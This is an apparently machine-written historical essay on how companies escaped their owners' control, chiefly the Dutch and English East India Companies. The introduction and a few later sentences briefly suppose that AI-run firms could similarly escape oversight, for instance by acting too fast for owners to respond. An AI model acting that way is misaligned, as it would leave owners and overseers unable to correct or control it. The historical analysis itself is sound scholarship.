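# Companies that escaped their owners' control, from the East India Companies to firms run by AI

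## How owners control a company, and what it means to lose control

A company escapes its owners' control when the people with the legal claim to it can no longer set its aims, replace its managers or wind it up. This has happened for about as long as business companies have existed. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, gave its shareholders no vote. In the mid-twentieth century the managers of many large American corporations answered to nobody in particular, and in the 1990s insiders took over many newly privatized Russian enterprises. Governments and founders have lost control of companies too, as well as large groups of investors.

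People who debate AI-run firms, in which AI agents make the main business decisions, now cite these cases because a company is itself an artificial agent, and owners and states have spent four centuries trying to control such agents. They disagree about how much of that experience applies to a software manager, which has no salary to lose and cannot be imprisoned.

### What a company is in law

The law treats a company as a person separate from everyone who has put money into it, so the company owns property, signs contracts and goes to court in its own name. Lawyers call this legal personality. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) lists it among five features that business corporations share in virtually every major economy. The others are limited liability, transferable shares, management by a board and ownership by investors. All five make it easier to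 raise money from strangers, but several also weaken those investors' control over the money once they have handed it over.

Legal personality locks in a company's capital. The company owns its assets, so a shareholder who wants to leave cannot demand a share of them, and neither can the shareholder's personal creditors. An investor's bankruptcy or a dispute among investors therefore cannot break up a working business. But investors can no longer threaten to withdraw their money from the company, which was an old and effective form of pressure.

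Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but the company's creditors have no claim on their houses or savings. English law made this a standard feature of joint-stock companies (companies with capital divided into shares) only in the mid-nineteenth century, and California held shareholders personally liable until 1931. Investors whose whole fortune is at stake want a say in how the business runs, but when they can lose only a fixed sum, they can spread their money over many companies and give little attention to any of them.

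Shareholders who cannot withdraw their money can still sell their shares. The Scottish economist Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that a partner in a private firm may give notice and demand payment, while a member of a joint-stock company can only sell to someone else. The price may be more or less than the amount credited to the member in the company's books.

Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires the officers who run the business day to day. Officers propose and carry out decisions, and the board approves the important ones and watches the results. Apart from electing directors, shareholders vote only on the largest matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, its founding document.

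Shareholders are the owners in this scheme because they hold both the right to control the firm, mainly by voting, and the residual claim, which is the right to whatever profit remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. The two rights are paired because shareholders, unlike lenders, have no contract that fixes what the company owes them, so they gain or lose with every decision. In a nonprofit nobody may hold both rights, so it has no owners in this sense.

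### Other people's money

Discussions of what can go wrong usually start with Adam Smith's remark about company directors. Because directors are "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own", he wrote, they can't be expected to watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners watching over their own. He also wrote that most shareholders seldom pretended to understand the business and took whatever dividend the directors thought proper.

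The *Editor's Introduction* to a later edition shows that the remark belongs to a section Smith added to the third edition, published at the end of 1784, though writers often date it to 1776, when the book first appeared. In December 1782 Smith had promised his publisher a short history of "all the trading companies in Great Britain", and the remark is the general lesson he drew from that history.

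The South Sea Company, which had an immense number of shareholders and a capital that once exceeded £33 million, sent ten annual trading ships to Spanish America and made a considerable profit on only one. The company's agents blamed the trading losses on Spanish extortion, but Smith thought the more likely cause was the agents themselves, some of whom had reportedly made great fortunes in a single year. The company also lost more than £237,000 on a whaling venture it began in 1724. The Hudson's Bay Company did much better with very few shareholders and perhaps £110,000 of capital, which fits Smith's argument. But no competitor ever tried to enter its trading area, so its success does not show how much having few owners helped.

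Smith concluded from this that joint-stock companies could seldom survive in foreign trade without a monopoly. That would have been badly wrong as a forecast for business in general, since almost all large firms in market economies are now corporations. The incentive he identified was real, but owners and lawmakers have found ways to contain it some of the time.

Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. In *Agency Problems, Legal Strategies, and Enforcement*, Armour, Hansmann and Kraakman (2009) define it broadly as arising whenever one party (the principal) depends for its welfare on what another party (the agent) does. The agent usually knows more, so the principal cannot easily check whether the work is as good as promised. The agent can then skimp on the work or quietly keep part of what belongs to the principal. Monitoring helps, but it costs money too. Michael Jensen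 and William Meckling built the standard model of these "agency costs" in 1976.

Control is harder when a company has many owners. A thousand shareholders have to find one another and agree before they can act, so they leave more to the managers. If they want different things, it also becomes hard to say what a faithful manager would do. When shares are spread so widely that managers make the decisions instead of owners, scholars call this the separation of ownership and control.

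### Six means of control, and what each one needs

Owners have to know what a manager is doing before they can change it. They may also need someone to replace the manager, a penalty the manager wants to avoid, and someone able to impose it. The six means of control that recur in the history of companies depend on these conditions to different degrees.

Withdrawing capital is the bluntest way for owners to exert control. In a partnership at will, any partner can dissolve the firm. Company law gives shareholders much less power to withdraw. In some countries, those who object to a merger can claim the value their shares had before it. Otherwise, shareholders who want to leave have to sell their shares, and an informed buyer will pay only a price that already allows for future mismanagement. The company keeps its capital when shares change hands. Selling therefore protects shareholders who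 learn of trouble early, and it puts the most pressure on companies that still need to raise money from investors.

Voting managers out takes more work. Someone has to notice that the company is doing badly, find better candidates and win over the other shareholders, in a proxy contest if the board opposes the change. A shareholder who owns a thousandth of the shares and pays for such a campaign bears the whole cost but gets only a thousandth of the gain. The rules can add further obstacles, as Goshen and Squire note in *Principal Costs* (2016). Shareholders in most American public companies can replace directors only once a year. On a staggered board, each seat comes up for election only every third year. The dual-class shares of Google and Facebook concentrate the votes among a few shareholders, which prevents outside investors from replacing directors at all.

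In a takeover, one buyer acquires the shares of many passive holders and gains both the votes and a stake large enough to make using them worthwhile. Competition among such buyers is called the market for corporate control. The threat of a bid can discipline managers even if they never receive one. Takeovers require voting shares that can be freely traded, a bidder with a great deal of money, and a board that cannot block the sale.

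Owners can use pay to influence a manager without replacing them. Stock options, for example, make an executive richer when the share price rises. This works only if the executive wants the money and cannot fake the measure of success. Armour and colleagues also describe the opposite approach, which they call trusteeship. It removes any chance of personal gain and relies on conscience, pride and reputation. Many countries use independent directors in this way to approve deals between a company and its managers.

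Legal liability requires better evidence than any of these. A shareholder can vote against a director on a hunch, but a judge needs facts that an outsider can verify. Some of the law consists of precise rules, such as limits on dividends. Much of it consists of open standards, such as the requirement that a director's dealings with the company be "entirely fair", which a court can apply only by evaluating a business decision after the event. Liability therefore depends on competent and honest courts, compulsory disclosure, and lawyers with a reason to bring the case. It also has to fall on the right person, because a fine that the company pays out of its shareholders' money may not affect the manager who caused it.

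A government can do more to control a company than shareholders can, since it can prosecute managers, refuse approvals or abolish the company. By 1730 the Royal African Company, which traded in gold, ivory and enslaved people, could no longer maintain its forts. Parliament paid £10,000 a year towards them, and later dissolved the bankrupt company and gave the forts to a successor. But governments have their own purposes. In 1698 Parliament chartered a rival to the English East India Company because its backers offered the state a loan of £2 million, while the existing company offered £700,000.

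Owners can rarely control managers with only one of these checks. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Exit, Voice, and Liability*, examined the main checks on managers since the Renaissance and found that rights to withdraw, to take part in management and to sue typically reinforce one another. Only narrow limits on what managers may decide can substitute for the other checks. They also found that some owners can use the same rights to take value from other owners, a conflict they consider often more serious than the one between owners and managers. An apparent dispute between owners and managers may actually be between groups of owners.

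### Three kinds of escape

When the means of control fail, managers may enrich themselves, as the South Sea Company's agents did. Such theft is the simplest of the possible results, because the managers' gain is the owners' loss and honest accounts would reveal it.

An organisation can also pursue its own growth without anyone stealing from it. Managers keep the profits in the business, hire more people and enter new fields, and each step looks defensible. Smith saw something like this in the English East India Company, whose employees in India fell under "the spirit of war and conquest" around 1748. Their victories brought in territorial revenues estimated at the time at more than £3 million a year, and the dividend rose, but by the late 1760s the company also had debts of £6 million or £7 million. This sort of growth is hard to recognise as a problem at the time because shareholders may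 be doing well out of it.

The conquests led to a third kind of escape, in which a company governs people who have no say in it. Smith called such companies "destructive to those which have the misfortune to fall under their government" (reprinted by The Victorian Web). He didn't blame the character of the company's employees. He thought their situation had led them to act as they did, and that their loudest critics would probably have done no better in their place.

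Giving shareholders more power would not solve this. A company can misgovern a province on its owners' instructions, and closer supervision by shareholders would have made the Royal African Company better run, but still a slave trader. Owners and the people a company affects can each gain control at the other's expense. Limited liability is a modern example. A bank can charge a risky company more interest, but a passer-by whom the company injures had no chance to negotiate. Armour and colleagues doubt that the rule has any social value when it shields shareholders from such victims' claims.

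### The case for leaving managers some freedom

A serious body of opinion holds that directors should not be the shareholders' agents at all. Blair and Stout (1999), in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, start from work that people can only do together. Suppose ten researchers develop a drug. One finds the active ingredient, another designs the production method, others test for side effects, and nobody can say how much of the final value each person contributed. If they agree on equal shares in advance, each has a reason to slack, because a researcher whose extra effort costs 100 and adds 500 to the total gets only 50 of it. If they wait to divide the value until afterwards, they will waste time and money fighting over it. Putting one researcher in charge does not help much. The others have invested years and skills in this drug that are worth little elsewhere, and they will hold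 back if they expect the one in charge to keep the surplus.

Blair and Stout's solution is for all the team's members to hand control to someone outside the team. In a public company, this is the board, which sits at the top of what they call a "mediating hierarchy". The company itself owns the assets, and the board decides how investors, managers, employees and others share the proceeds. The board can do this credibly only if none of them, including shareholders, can give it orders.

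According to *Team Production Revisited* (2021), the model still describes American law well, even though shareholders gained a good deal of power in the two decades after it appeared. However, *The Normative Desirability of The Mediating Hierarch* (2015) points out that the theory explains who decides much better than it explains what criterion they should use. This matters because a board that takes orders from nobody and has no agreed criterion can justify almost any decision, including one that puts its own comfort first.

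Goshen and Squire defend managerial independence on the different ground that owners do damage too. Whoever holds control can make honest mistakes (competence costs) or act selfishly (conflict costs). Investors and managers can each do both, so there are four kinds of cost, and the best arrangement for a firm is the one with the smallest total. A rich investor who knows nothing about finance will buy overpriced shares. Hiring a manager avoids those mistakes but creates a risk of disloyalty. Any shift of control between investors and managers reduces the costs caused by the side that loses control and increases those caused by the side that gains it. The trade-off differs from firm to firm, so Goshen and Squire oppose laws that impose the same structure on all of them.

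Goshen and Squire's main evidence is that investors choose to give up control. People buy shares in companies with staggered boards and dual-class shares, and they commit money to private-equity funds for ten years or more with no right to replace the managers. But buyers who expect mismanagement pay less, so their willingness to buy shows only that the price was low enough. Goshen and Squire also predict that studies which properly allow for differences between firms will find no correlation between such structures and a firm's value, and they report that most studies fit this prediction. This gives their argument some support, but a study with poor measurements would also find no correlation.

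Still, the argument that owners can have too much control seems right, and it complicates the idea of a company escaping its owners. Owners who delegate power in return for better management have not lost control in any troubling sense. Entrenchment, where managers are safe from removal however badly they perform, is more troubling, and the same legal device can be used for either purpose. Much depends on whether the owners can take the power back if the arrangement works out badly. Investors in a private-equity fund give up the right to dismiss the managers for the life of the fund, while outside shareholders in Google or Facebook never had that right.

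## The Dutch East India Company, 1602 to 1799: shareholders without a vote

The Dutch East India Company (VOC, from its Dutch initials) began as a merger. In the late 1590s merchants in several Dutch ports started sending ships to Asia for spices. They formed a new partnership for each voyage, and when the ships came home the managers sold the cargo, presented accounts and divided the proceeds. An investor who disliked the result could stay out of the next voyage. But the rival partnerships bid up prices in Asia and undercut one another at home, while the Dutch Republic was fighting a war of independence against Spain, whose king also ruled Portugal. The States General, the assembly of the Republic's seven provinces, therefore pushed the partnerships into a single company. On 20 March 1602 it granted the company a monopoly of Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope for 21 years.

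People could invest as much or as little as they liked, and together they put in about 6.4 million guilders. Investors had no general meeting and no say in who ran the company.

### Who answered to whom

The company had six chambers, in Amsterdam, Zeeland, Delft, Rotterdam, Hoorn and Enkhuizen. Each raised its own capital, fitted out its own ships and kept its own register of shareholders. A central board, the Heren XVII (Lords Seventeen), decided how many ships to send and where. Amsterdam put up more than half the capital but had only eight of the seventeen seats, so it could not outvote the others.

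The founding directors were mostly managers of the earlier partnerships, and they had helped negotiate the charter that named them. They held their seats for life. The charter, which Reynders (2009) translated in *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*, also let the remaining directors of a chamber propose three candidates when a seat needed filling, from whom the provincial government picked one. The province of Holland, home to five of the six chambers, passed that choice to the mayors of the cities concerned. Two or three of Amsterdam's four mayors were usually VOC directors.

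In Asia the company could make treaties in the name of the States General, build forts, keep soldiers and appoint governors and judges. These officers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the company. Fleet commanders had to report to the States General on their return. The States General also settled any important matter on which the Seventeen could not agree.

Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker argue in *An Admiralty for Asia* (2010) that the VOC was a private trading company with added public duties, and that historians who treat it as the forerunner of the modern corporation have overlooked how oddly it was governed. They find that its governance most closely resembled that of the Dutch admiralties, local boards that ran the navy and charged shipping for protection. Of the charter's 46 articles, they count 22 that concern the directors and only six that deal with the shareholders.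 The charter was a contract between the directors and the States General. Shareholders signed only the preamble to the subscription register, which made the company look like an ordinary partnership with an unusually long life. In an ordinary partnership, though, partners could see the books at any time and expected accounts every year.

*Shareholder Activism at the Dutch East India Company 1622* (de Jongh, 2010) offers a different explanation. Many investors in the early voyages had dealt with one director they knew and had no direct link to the partnership. They could do without formal rights because each venture soon ended, and capital was so plentiful that nobody had to offer them better terms. On this account, the founders kept this arrangement out of habit, even though the new company would last much longer.

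The two explanations are compatible, but Gelderblom and colleagues have good evidence that the state's interests kept the arrangement in place. In 1606 the government of Holland circulated a draft charter for a West India Company that would trade in the Atlantic. Larger shareholders would have elected its directors and audited its books, and it would have kept separate accounts for war and trade. People in government evidently knew by then what was wrong with the VOC, but later drafts dropped the shareholders' rights.

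The state used the company for war. The admiral of its first fleet carried secret orders, to be opened only after he had passed the Cape, to attack the Spanish and Portuguese. In a petition of 1606, which DeSeve (2024) quotes, the jurist Hugo Grotius reminded the States General that it had itself called such attacks the main reason for founding the company. But the directors were not fully obedient. The States General had to tell them repeatedly to fight harder, and the directors billed it for the forts and soldiers. By 1615 they were receiving a subsidy of 300,000 guilders a year.

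### The right to withdraw

Shareholders did have one strong right, which was that after ten years the directors had to present full accounts in public and any shareholder could then withdraw their money. Directors who had done badly would have to find cash to repay them after the company had spent it on ships, forts and trading posts.

By 1606 there were signs that many shareholders would want to leave. Investors in the fleet of 1602 had been allowed to keep their money in a separate account, and those who did received 225 per cent of their stake between 1605 and 1610. Everyone else had received nothing. The company's share price fell from 140 per cent of face value in 1605 to 80 per cent in 1606.

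The directors asked the States General to waive the accounts due in April 1612 because they feared that disclosure would set off a rush of withdrawals. They also argued that accounts would help Spanish and English competitors, that long-term investments could not be partly liquidated, and that anyone who wanted to leave could sell their shares on the exchange. The States General at first demanded full accounts for the first ten years, annual accounts after that, and access to board meetings for some shareholders. In November 1613, not wanting to weaken the company further, it let the directors carry on without presenting any accounts. The decision, which Gelderblom and colleagues call a flagrant breach of the charter, made the company's capital permanent.

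The dividends the directors declared between 1610 and 1612 came to 162.5 per cent of the capital, which is exactly the original stake plus ten years' interest at 6.25 per cent. Gelderblom and colleagues suspect that the directors chose this figure so that they could claim to owe the shareholders nothing. Much of the payment consisted of spices, which the directors valued above the market price.

There is a case for what the States General did. Dari-Mattiacci, Gelderblom and colleagues (2017), in *The Emergence of the Corporate Form*, argue that trade with Asia needed capital that investors could not withdraw, even though investors lost a great deal of control as a result. The English East India Company, which had no permanent capital until the 1650s, was financially weaker for decades. According to the same paper, long-term profits eventually made up for the shareholders' loss of control.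 That may well be true, but nobody had asked the shareholders, and nobody in 1613 could guarantee the profits. The change was also unplanned. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2013), in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation*, found that the company's legal form came from piecemeal repairs to a flawed design.

### Isaac Le Maire's attack on the share price

Isaac Le Maire, a large shareholder, had tried to defend the right to withdraw before it disappeared. A merchant from the Southern Netherlands, he subscribed 85,000 guilders in 1602. *Courting conflict* (Ekama 2018) identifies this as the largest single investment in any chamber. He was a director in Amsterdam until 1605. De Jongh writes that he had to resign, presumably under suspicion of fraud, while Gelderblom and colleagues think he probably despaired of a company that put fighting before trade. He had promised not to compete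 with the VOC, but he secretly discussed a rival company with the explorer Henry Hudson and with King Henri IV of France.

On 24 January 1609 Le Maire sent a long protest, or remonstrance, to Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the Republic's most senior official. He complained that the company sent out too few ships, borrowed to cover its losses and made no discoveries, and that its directors took no advice and enriched themselves. He asked that investors be free to withdraw in 1612, as the charter promised. But his main aim was to narrow the company's monopoly so that merchants like him could trade. Van Oldenbarnevelt turned him down a month later.

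Le Maire and a few partners then set out to push the share price down. They sold shares they did not own, for later delivery, and hoped to buy them for less before then. Traders now call this short selling, and a group that does it a bear syndicate. The partners supposedly spread false rumours as well, and a bookkeeper at the Amsterdam chamber allegedly entered fake transactions in the register for them.

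The scheme depended on the shareholders' right to withdraw their money in 1612. If the share price dropped below face value, they would do better to withdraw than to sell. If enough of them withdrew, the company would have to be wound up, and Le Maire could found new companies in its place.

The share price fell from 212 per cent in 1607 to 126 per cent in 1609. The directors asked for help, and in February 1610 the authorities banned people from selling shares they did not hold. Anonymous merchants objected, without success, that bad management had caused the fall. The directors then announced the company's first dividend, the price recovered, and several short sellers went bankrupt. Le Maire sold his own shares that year, presumably to meet his obligations.

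De Jongh credits the syndicate's attack with forcing that first dividend. But Le Maire is a poor example of a shareholder advocate, since he wanted to break up the company the shareholders owned. And once the States General had waived the accounts, a low share price no longer put the directors at risk of having to make many repayments at once.

### The complaining participants, 1622 to 1625

The charter was due to expire at the end of 1622. The directors, who had again presented no accounts, asked for another fifty years. Dividends had stopped after 1620, and the share price had fallen from 250 to 165 per cent in two years. This time the protest came from a large group, the *dolerende participanten* or complaining participants, who held almost 40 per cent of the capital. They wanted to keep the company and change how it was run.

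They made their case in anonymous pamphlets. One pamphleteer joked that the directors must have smeared the account book with bacon and let the dogs eat it. The pamphlets also made some precise charges, the strongest of which was about pay. The directors shared a commission of 1 per cent on the cost of fitting out the ships and another 1 per cent on the returns, so they earned more when a fleet cost more. A director who also sold the company beef, rope or biscuit at a high price profited from both the sale and the commission. The pamphleteers claimed that open tenders would cut the cost of building ships by a third, and that the chambers built far larger ships than the trade required.

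They also accused directors of buying silk from the company for a third less than merchants would have paid, then reselling it to the same merchants within hours. Some directors were said to sell the company's shares short, which would have given them a reason to hope for bad news from Asia. These were polemics by people with money at stake, but the directors' replies were weak. They denied abusing their position but did not deny trading in the shares, and argued that the charter did not expressly forbid them to do business with the company.

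The protesters asked for an audit, a fixed salary for directors and regular access to the books for a committee of large shareholders. They also wanted a quarter or a third of the directors to retire every two years, with the large shareholders nominating their replacements. Some pamphlets went further and demanded direct elections, as in the English East India Company, whose members chose their governors every year. One proposed that the state take over the wars and the forts and leave the merchants to trade.

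The protesters had no votes and could not withdraw their capital from the VOC. The government of Holland barred them from going to court, banned one of the pamphlets, and offered 400 guilders for the name of its author or printer. But they could still refuse to invest in the West India Company, which the States General had chartered in 1621 and which was struggling to raise money. They urged people to stay away, and subscriptions came in so slowly that the States General twice improved the terms for the new company's shareholders.

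The States General renewed the VOC's charter for 21 years, with changes that it settled between December 1622 and March 1623. On paper, the protesters won a good deal:

- Directors would retire in rotation, and large shareholders would help to nominate new ones.
- Directors could buy from the company only at fixed prices or at public auction, and needed official approval to sell to it.
- Their commission on the cost of fitting out ships ended, which left them with 1 per cent of the profits.
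- Nine sworn shareholders, the Heren IX, would examine the yearly balance sheet and advise the Seventeen.
- Shareholders' auditors would inspect the accounts, and in principle there would be a dividend every year.

The directors evaded much of this within two years. City magistrates had to approve the directors' sales to the company, and many directors were city magistrates themselves. In Amsterdam the directors refused to publish a list of the large shareholders and invited only friendly ones to choose the city's members of the Nine. Members of the Nine often hoped to become directors too, and Ekama cites the historian Lodewijk Petram's judgement that they turned into deputy directors instead of watchdogs. The Amsterdam directors also delayed the audit, reported documents missing and ignored instructions from the States General. In 1624 they removed the books and declared the matter closed.

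The protesters' last big demand was that the Nine should have a vote alongside the Seventeen. Six of the seven provinces supported it, but Holland blocked it. In 1625 the States General needed favours from the company, which had captured two French ships and was reluctant to honour bills that Dutch diplomats had drawn on it in England. The States General stopped pressing for the accounts, and the protest died out.

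The change to directors' pay seems to have lasted, and from 1647 they received a fixed sum. The change removed a bad incentive without requiring anyone to watch the directors, which may be why it outlasted the new forms of supervision.

### Leaving one at a time

Shareholders who were unhappy after 1625 could still sell their shares easily. Trading had begun before investors had paid the last instalment of their subscriptions. The buyer and seller signed a form in front of a director, and the bookkeeper moved the shares from the seller's account to the buyer's, with no money leaving the company's treasury.

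Shareholders who sold their shares were replaced by the buyers, whereas a thousand withdrawing their capital at once could have closed the company. The people who cared most about bad management were also the most likely to have sold.

A low share price didn't do the directors much harm either. The company borrowed when it needed money, and one pamphlet put its loans at 77 "tons of gold", or 7.7 million guilders, which was more than the shareholders had subscribed. A buyer who collected cheap shares could not dismiss a director, because the shares carried no such right.

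Share trading grew quickly in the 1630s and 1640s. Petram reads this as a sign that investors had accepted their lack of power and increasingly wanted short-term gains from the market. Regular cash dividends helped too. Ekama reports no comparable conflict at any later renewal of the charter, and no meaningful change in the company's internal organisation until well into the eighteenth century.

### Batavia and the Banda Islands

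The directors, in turn, had to control agents who were far away in Asia. In 1619 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, seized Jakarta after his forces had nearly burned it down, and rebuilt it as Batavia, the company's Asian headquarters. Sending a letter to the Netherlands and getting a reply could take well over a year, so the governor-general and his council made policy on the spot. The Seventeen often learned of a decision too late to change it.

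The company's employees in Asia also traded for themselves. The company prohibited most of this private trade, but they continued it, often using the company's ships and contacts. The directors could dismiss a corrupt governor, but they relied largely on his colleagues to report the corruption, and those colleagues might be corrupt too. The shareholders had much the same difficulty finding out what the directors were doing.

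In 1621 Coen conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only significant source of nutmeg and mace (de Jongh dates the conquest to 1622). The islanders had kept selling to other buyers despite treaties that promised the company their whole crop. Coen's forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of the population, and the company divided the land into plantations worked by enslaved people.

Coen chose the methods, but he was not an employee out of control, because the directors had wanted the monopoly and they kept it. The Bandanese lived under a company with the powers of a state but had no standing in it. De Jongh notes that the nutmeg monopoly, and later those in cloves and cinnamon, brought in the dividends that kept shareholders quiet after 1625. The company's power over people in Asia thus helped end the shareholders' revolt against its directors.

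### Bankruptcy and the state

The VOC survived for 170 years after the complaining participants gave up, so weak control by its owners cannot have been quickly fatal. The English company gradually overtook it during the eighteenth century, and the VOC never recovered from the war with Britain from 1780 to 1784. The British captured its ships and some of its trading posts, cargoes stopped arriving, and it could no longer pay its debts without public help.

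In 1795 French troops and Dutch revolutionaries overthrew the old Republic. The new government dismissed the directors and in 1796 replaced them with a state committee. It let the company's charter lapse at the end of 1799 and took over its remaining territories in Asia and its very large debts.

The state takeover removed all the directors at once, which the shareholders had never come close to doing. But it restored nothing to the shareholders, because the business was already bankrupt and control passed to the state. The state did better, acquiring a colonial empire along with the debts. It now directly governed the places that the company had governed on its behalf, and the people who lived there had no more say than before.

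The state could have acted much earlier, since it had written the charter, could overrule the directors, and could set new terms at each renewal. In 1613 and 1625 it used its power to protect the directors, partly because it needed the company and partly because the same families ran the state and the company. The government that finally dismissed the directors had just driven those families from office.

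## The English East India Company, 1757 to 1874: a trading company that governed India

Shareholders in the English East India Company had most of the rights that the Dutch protesters of 1622 asked for. They elected the directors and could overrule them in an assembly called the General Court or Court of Proprietors. They still lost control of the company. By the 1760s it ruled Bengal, though its directors had never planned to, and in 1772 it ran out of money.

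Shareholders could not reliably direct the board, the board could not control its employees in India, and Parliament could not govern the company. These failures made one another worse, because employees who came home rich bought shares and used their votes to protect themselves and their friends.

### What shareholders gave up in 1657

Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, dates the shareholders' loss of control to 1657. Until then, the company raised money for a voyage or a fixed number of years and repaid it at the end. In 1657 it issued stock with no end date. From then on, Watson argues, shareholders could no longer control or overrule the directors' decisions, and boards served the company's capital instead of the people who had supplied it. On this view, the corporation is already almost automatic, and putting AI on the board might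 be a small final step.

There is little evidence that 1657 was a turning point. Oliver Cromwell gave the company a new charter that year, but the document has not survived. In *The English East India Company's Transition to a Permanent Capital, 1600-1685*, Jennings (2024) thinks it quite unlikely that the charter made the capital permanent, and argues that the capital became permanent gradually through the company's own practices.

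The eighteenth-century record also contradicts the claim about countermanding. Bowen (1991), in *The 'Little Parliament'*, calls the General Court, the shareholders' assembly, the ultimate sovereign body within the company. In the 1760s the shareholders voted themselves a higher dividend, and in the early 1780s they refused to recall the company's governor-general, Warren Hastings, after the directors had agreed to do so. They kept their vote even though, like shareholders in the Dutch company, they had given up the right to withdraw their money.

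### Buying votes

The voting rules were simple and easy to abuse. According to *The Government of India*, a charter of 1698 lowered the holding required for one vote to £500 of stock and limited each member to five votes. By the mid-eighteenth century, anyone with at least £500 of stock had one vote, regardless of how much more they held.

A shareholder with £10,000 of stock therefore had one vote. But if he transferred £500 of it to each of twenty friends, it carried twenty votes, and the friends could transfer it back after the election. People called this splitting. The company had only 2,826 stock accounts in March 1773, so a rich man with enough friends could significantly affect the result.

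Both sides in the company's disputes brought in temporary shareholders to vote for them. In March 1764 Robert Clive, who had led the company's army in Bengal, proposed limiting the vote to people who had held their stock for four months. His supporters had already held theirs for some time. By the early 1770s directors were bringing in temporary shareholders six months before each annual election, risking their own fortunes for a post that paid £150 a year.

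Contemporaries complained that directors who needed votes would not discipline an employee with friends among the shareholders. Employees in India also followed the elections, and those who disobeyed an order could hope that new directors would take office before anyone punished them.

Shareholders in the General Court could catch directors misbehaving in London, where they could examine the accounts and question the people involved. In 1771 and 1772 a group of directors speculated improperly in the company's stock, and Bowen credits a few well-informed shareholders with exposing them through persistent questions. The scandal ruined the chairman, Sir George Colebrooke. Shareholders had much less chance of finding out what was happening in Calcutta.

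### Orders that arrived after the event

*Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) estimates that the company's traders in Asia were effectively six to eight months from any central authority. A reply from home took more than a year, as it did in the Dutch company. The directors got most of their information about India from the employees they were trying to supervise, and ships' officers carried the letters.

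Parker (1977) writes in *The Directors of the East India Company, 1754-1790* that the directors had steadfastly resisted their employees' moves towards acquiring territory for a century and a half before 1754. That is probably too generous, since the company fought a war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s. Jennings dates the company's emergence as a colonial and military power to the last third of the seventeenth century, and links this to its permanent capital, which could pay for forts and soldiers indefinitely. The historian Philip Stern calls the result a "company-state", a corporation that was itself a political power. Even so, the company did nothing before 1757 on the scale of what followed.

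In June 1757 Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey and installed a new one. After the company won again at Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Clive accepted the grant in August 1765. He could not have consulted the directors about the terms in time, so they learned months later that they were responsible for taxing a country much more populous than Britain.

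The conquests surprised the directors because India was so far away, but the directors could have refused the revenues once they knew about them. Instead, they kept the conquests and the revenues, and shareholders demanded a larger dividend.

The same thing happened forty years later, under much stricter rules. An act of 1784 declared that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, nevertheless conquered Mysore and fought the Maratha states of central and western India. The directors objected to the cost, but each campaign was well advanced before their objections could reach him, and ministers in London tolerated much of what he did because they feared French influence in India. Wellesley came home in 1805, and the company kept most of the land. In AI-run firms, managers could similarly act too quickly for the owners to respond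 in time.

### Private trade as theft and as pay

The company's employees traded on their own account, as the Dutch company's did. Smith and many later writers treated this private trade simply as waste and fraud, but two newer studies argue that it contributed to the company's success.

Erikson and Bearman studied the ships' captains. In 1680 the company stopped trading between Asian ports and left that business to individuals. It also let officers fill a sizeable part of the hold with their own goods on those voyages, which gave captains a reason to stay in Asia instead of returning to England on time. The company hired its ships and paid a charge when they were late, and these charges probably took up to 36 per cent of profits in some sailing seasons.

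Erikson and Bearman used the company's logs and ledgers to reconstruct 4,572 voyages made between 1601 and 1833. No captain recorded his own misconduct, so they counted a voyage as private trading if the ship stayed in Asia longer than the average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They excluded ships that only went back and forth between two ports, because the company sometimes hired ships out for such trips. Of the 1,070 voyages they examined from 1680 to 1764, 288 met this test. Voyages under more experienced captains met it more often, which supports the test. Where the captain had already visited at least four of the regions on his route, 27 of 41 voyages met it, compared with 66 of 367 where he had visited only one.

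They then removed these voyages from their map of the company's trade. For comparison, they removed the same number of other voyages to the same destinations from a second map. Without the private traders, the network in 1712, 1720 and 1728 broke into two unconnected parts. Removing the other voyages did less damage in every period. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports that later became part of the network.

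Part of this result follows from the definition, since ships that linger and double back will usually connect more ports. Erikson and Bearman also infer that the company benefited from better information and more reliable supplies, without measuring the effect on profits. But they make a good case that the captains created connections between ports that the directors had not planned. The directors complained about late ships throughout the period and offered bonuses to punctual captains. The Dutch company kept tighter control through Batavia and, according to Erikson and Bearman, missed opportunities such as direct trade with China.

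Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, goes further and argues that private trade and the threat of dismissal together made employees' contracts work. An employee who was using the company's resources to make money on his own account had a lot to lose if the company dismissed him. Salaries and the bonds that employees posted before they left England did little to keep them honest.

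Private trade took money from the company on many voyages, but allowing it may still have been cheaper than paying people properly for work that killed many of them. Erikson and Bearman cite death rates of 15 to 20 per cent per sailing season.

The arrangement worked only while dismissal was a serious threat. It worked tolerably well when employees were only merchants, but badly once they also governed the country they traded in. After Plassey, an employee in Bengal could get rich quickly from presents, embezzlement and trade that evaded local taxes under the company's exemption. He could then go home and vote in the General Court, so losing his job mattered much less to him.

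### The famine of 1770 and the empty treasury

The British state wanted a share of Bengal's revenues too. Under an agreement of 1767, the company kept its territory for two years and paid the state £400,000 a year (Chandra, 1932, *The Relations between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners*). Parliament also limited the dividend to 10 per cent, although the shareholders had just voted for 12½. In 1769 Parliament extended the arrangement for five years and let the dividend rise to 12½ per cent under certain conditions.

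These agreements assumed a large surplus, but war and administration used up most of the revenue. In 1769 the company ended a costly war against Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, on his terms.

Famine struck Bengal in 1770. Estimates of the death toll vary, but most are in the millions. Drought caused the shortage, and Adam Smith thought the company's employees had perhaps helped turn it into a famine by restricting the rice trade. The company kept collecting taxes, and its directors continued to declare dividends of 12 and 12½ per cent.

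The people who suffered most could not vote in the General Court or in elections to Parliament. Shareholders pressed for dividends, and the state received £400,000 a year from the same taxes.

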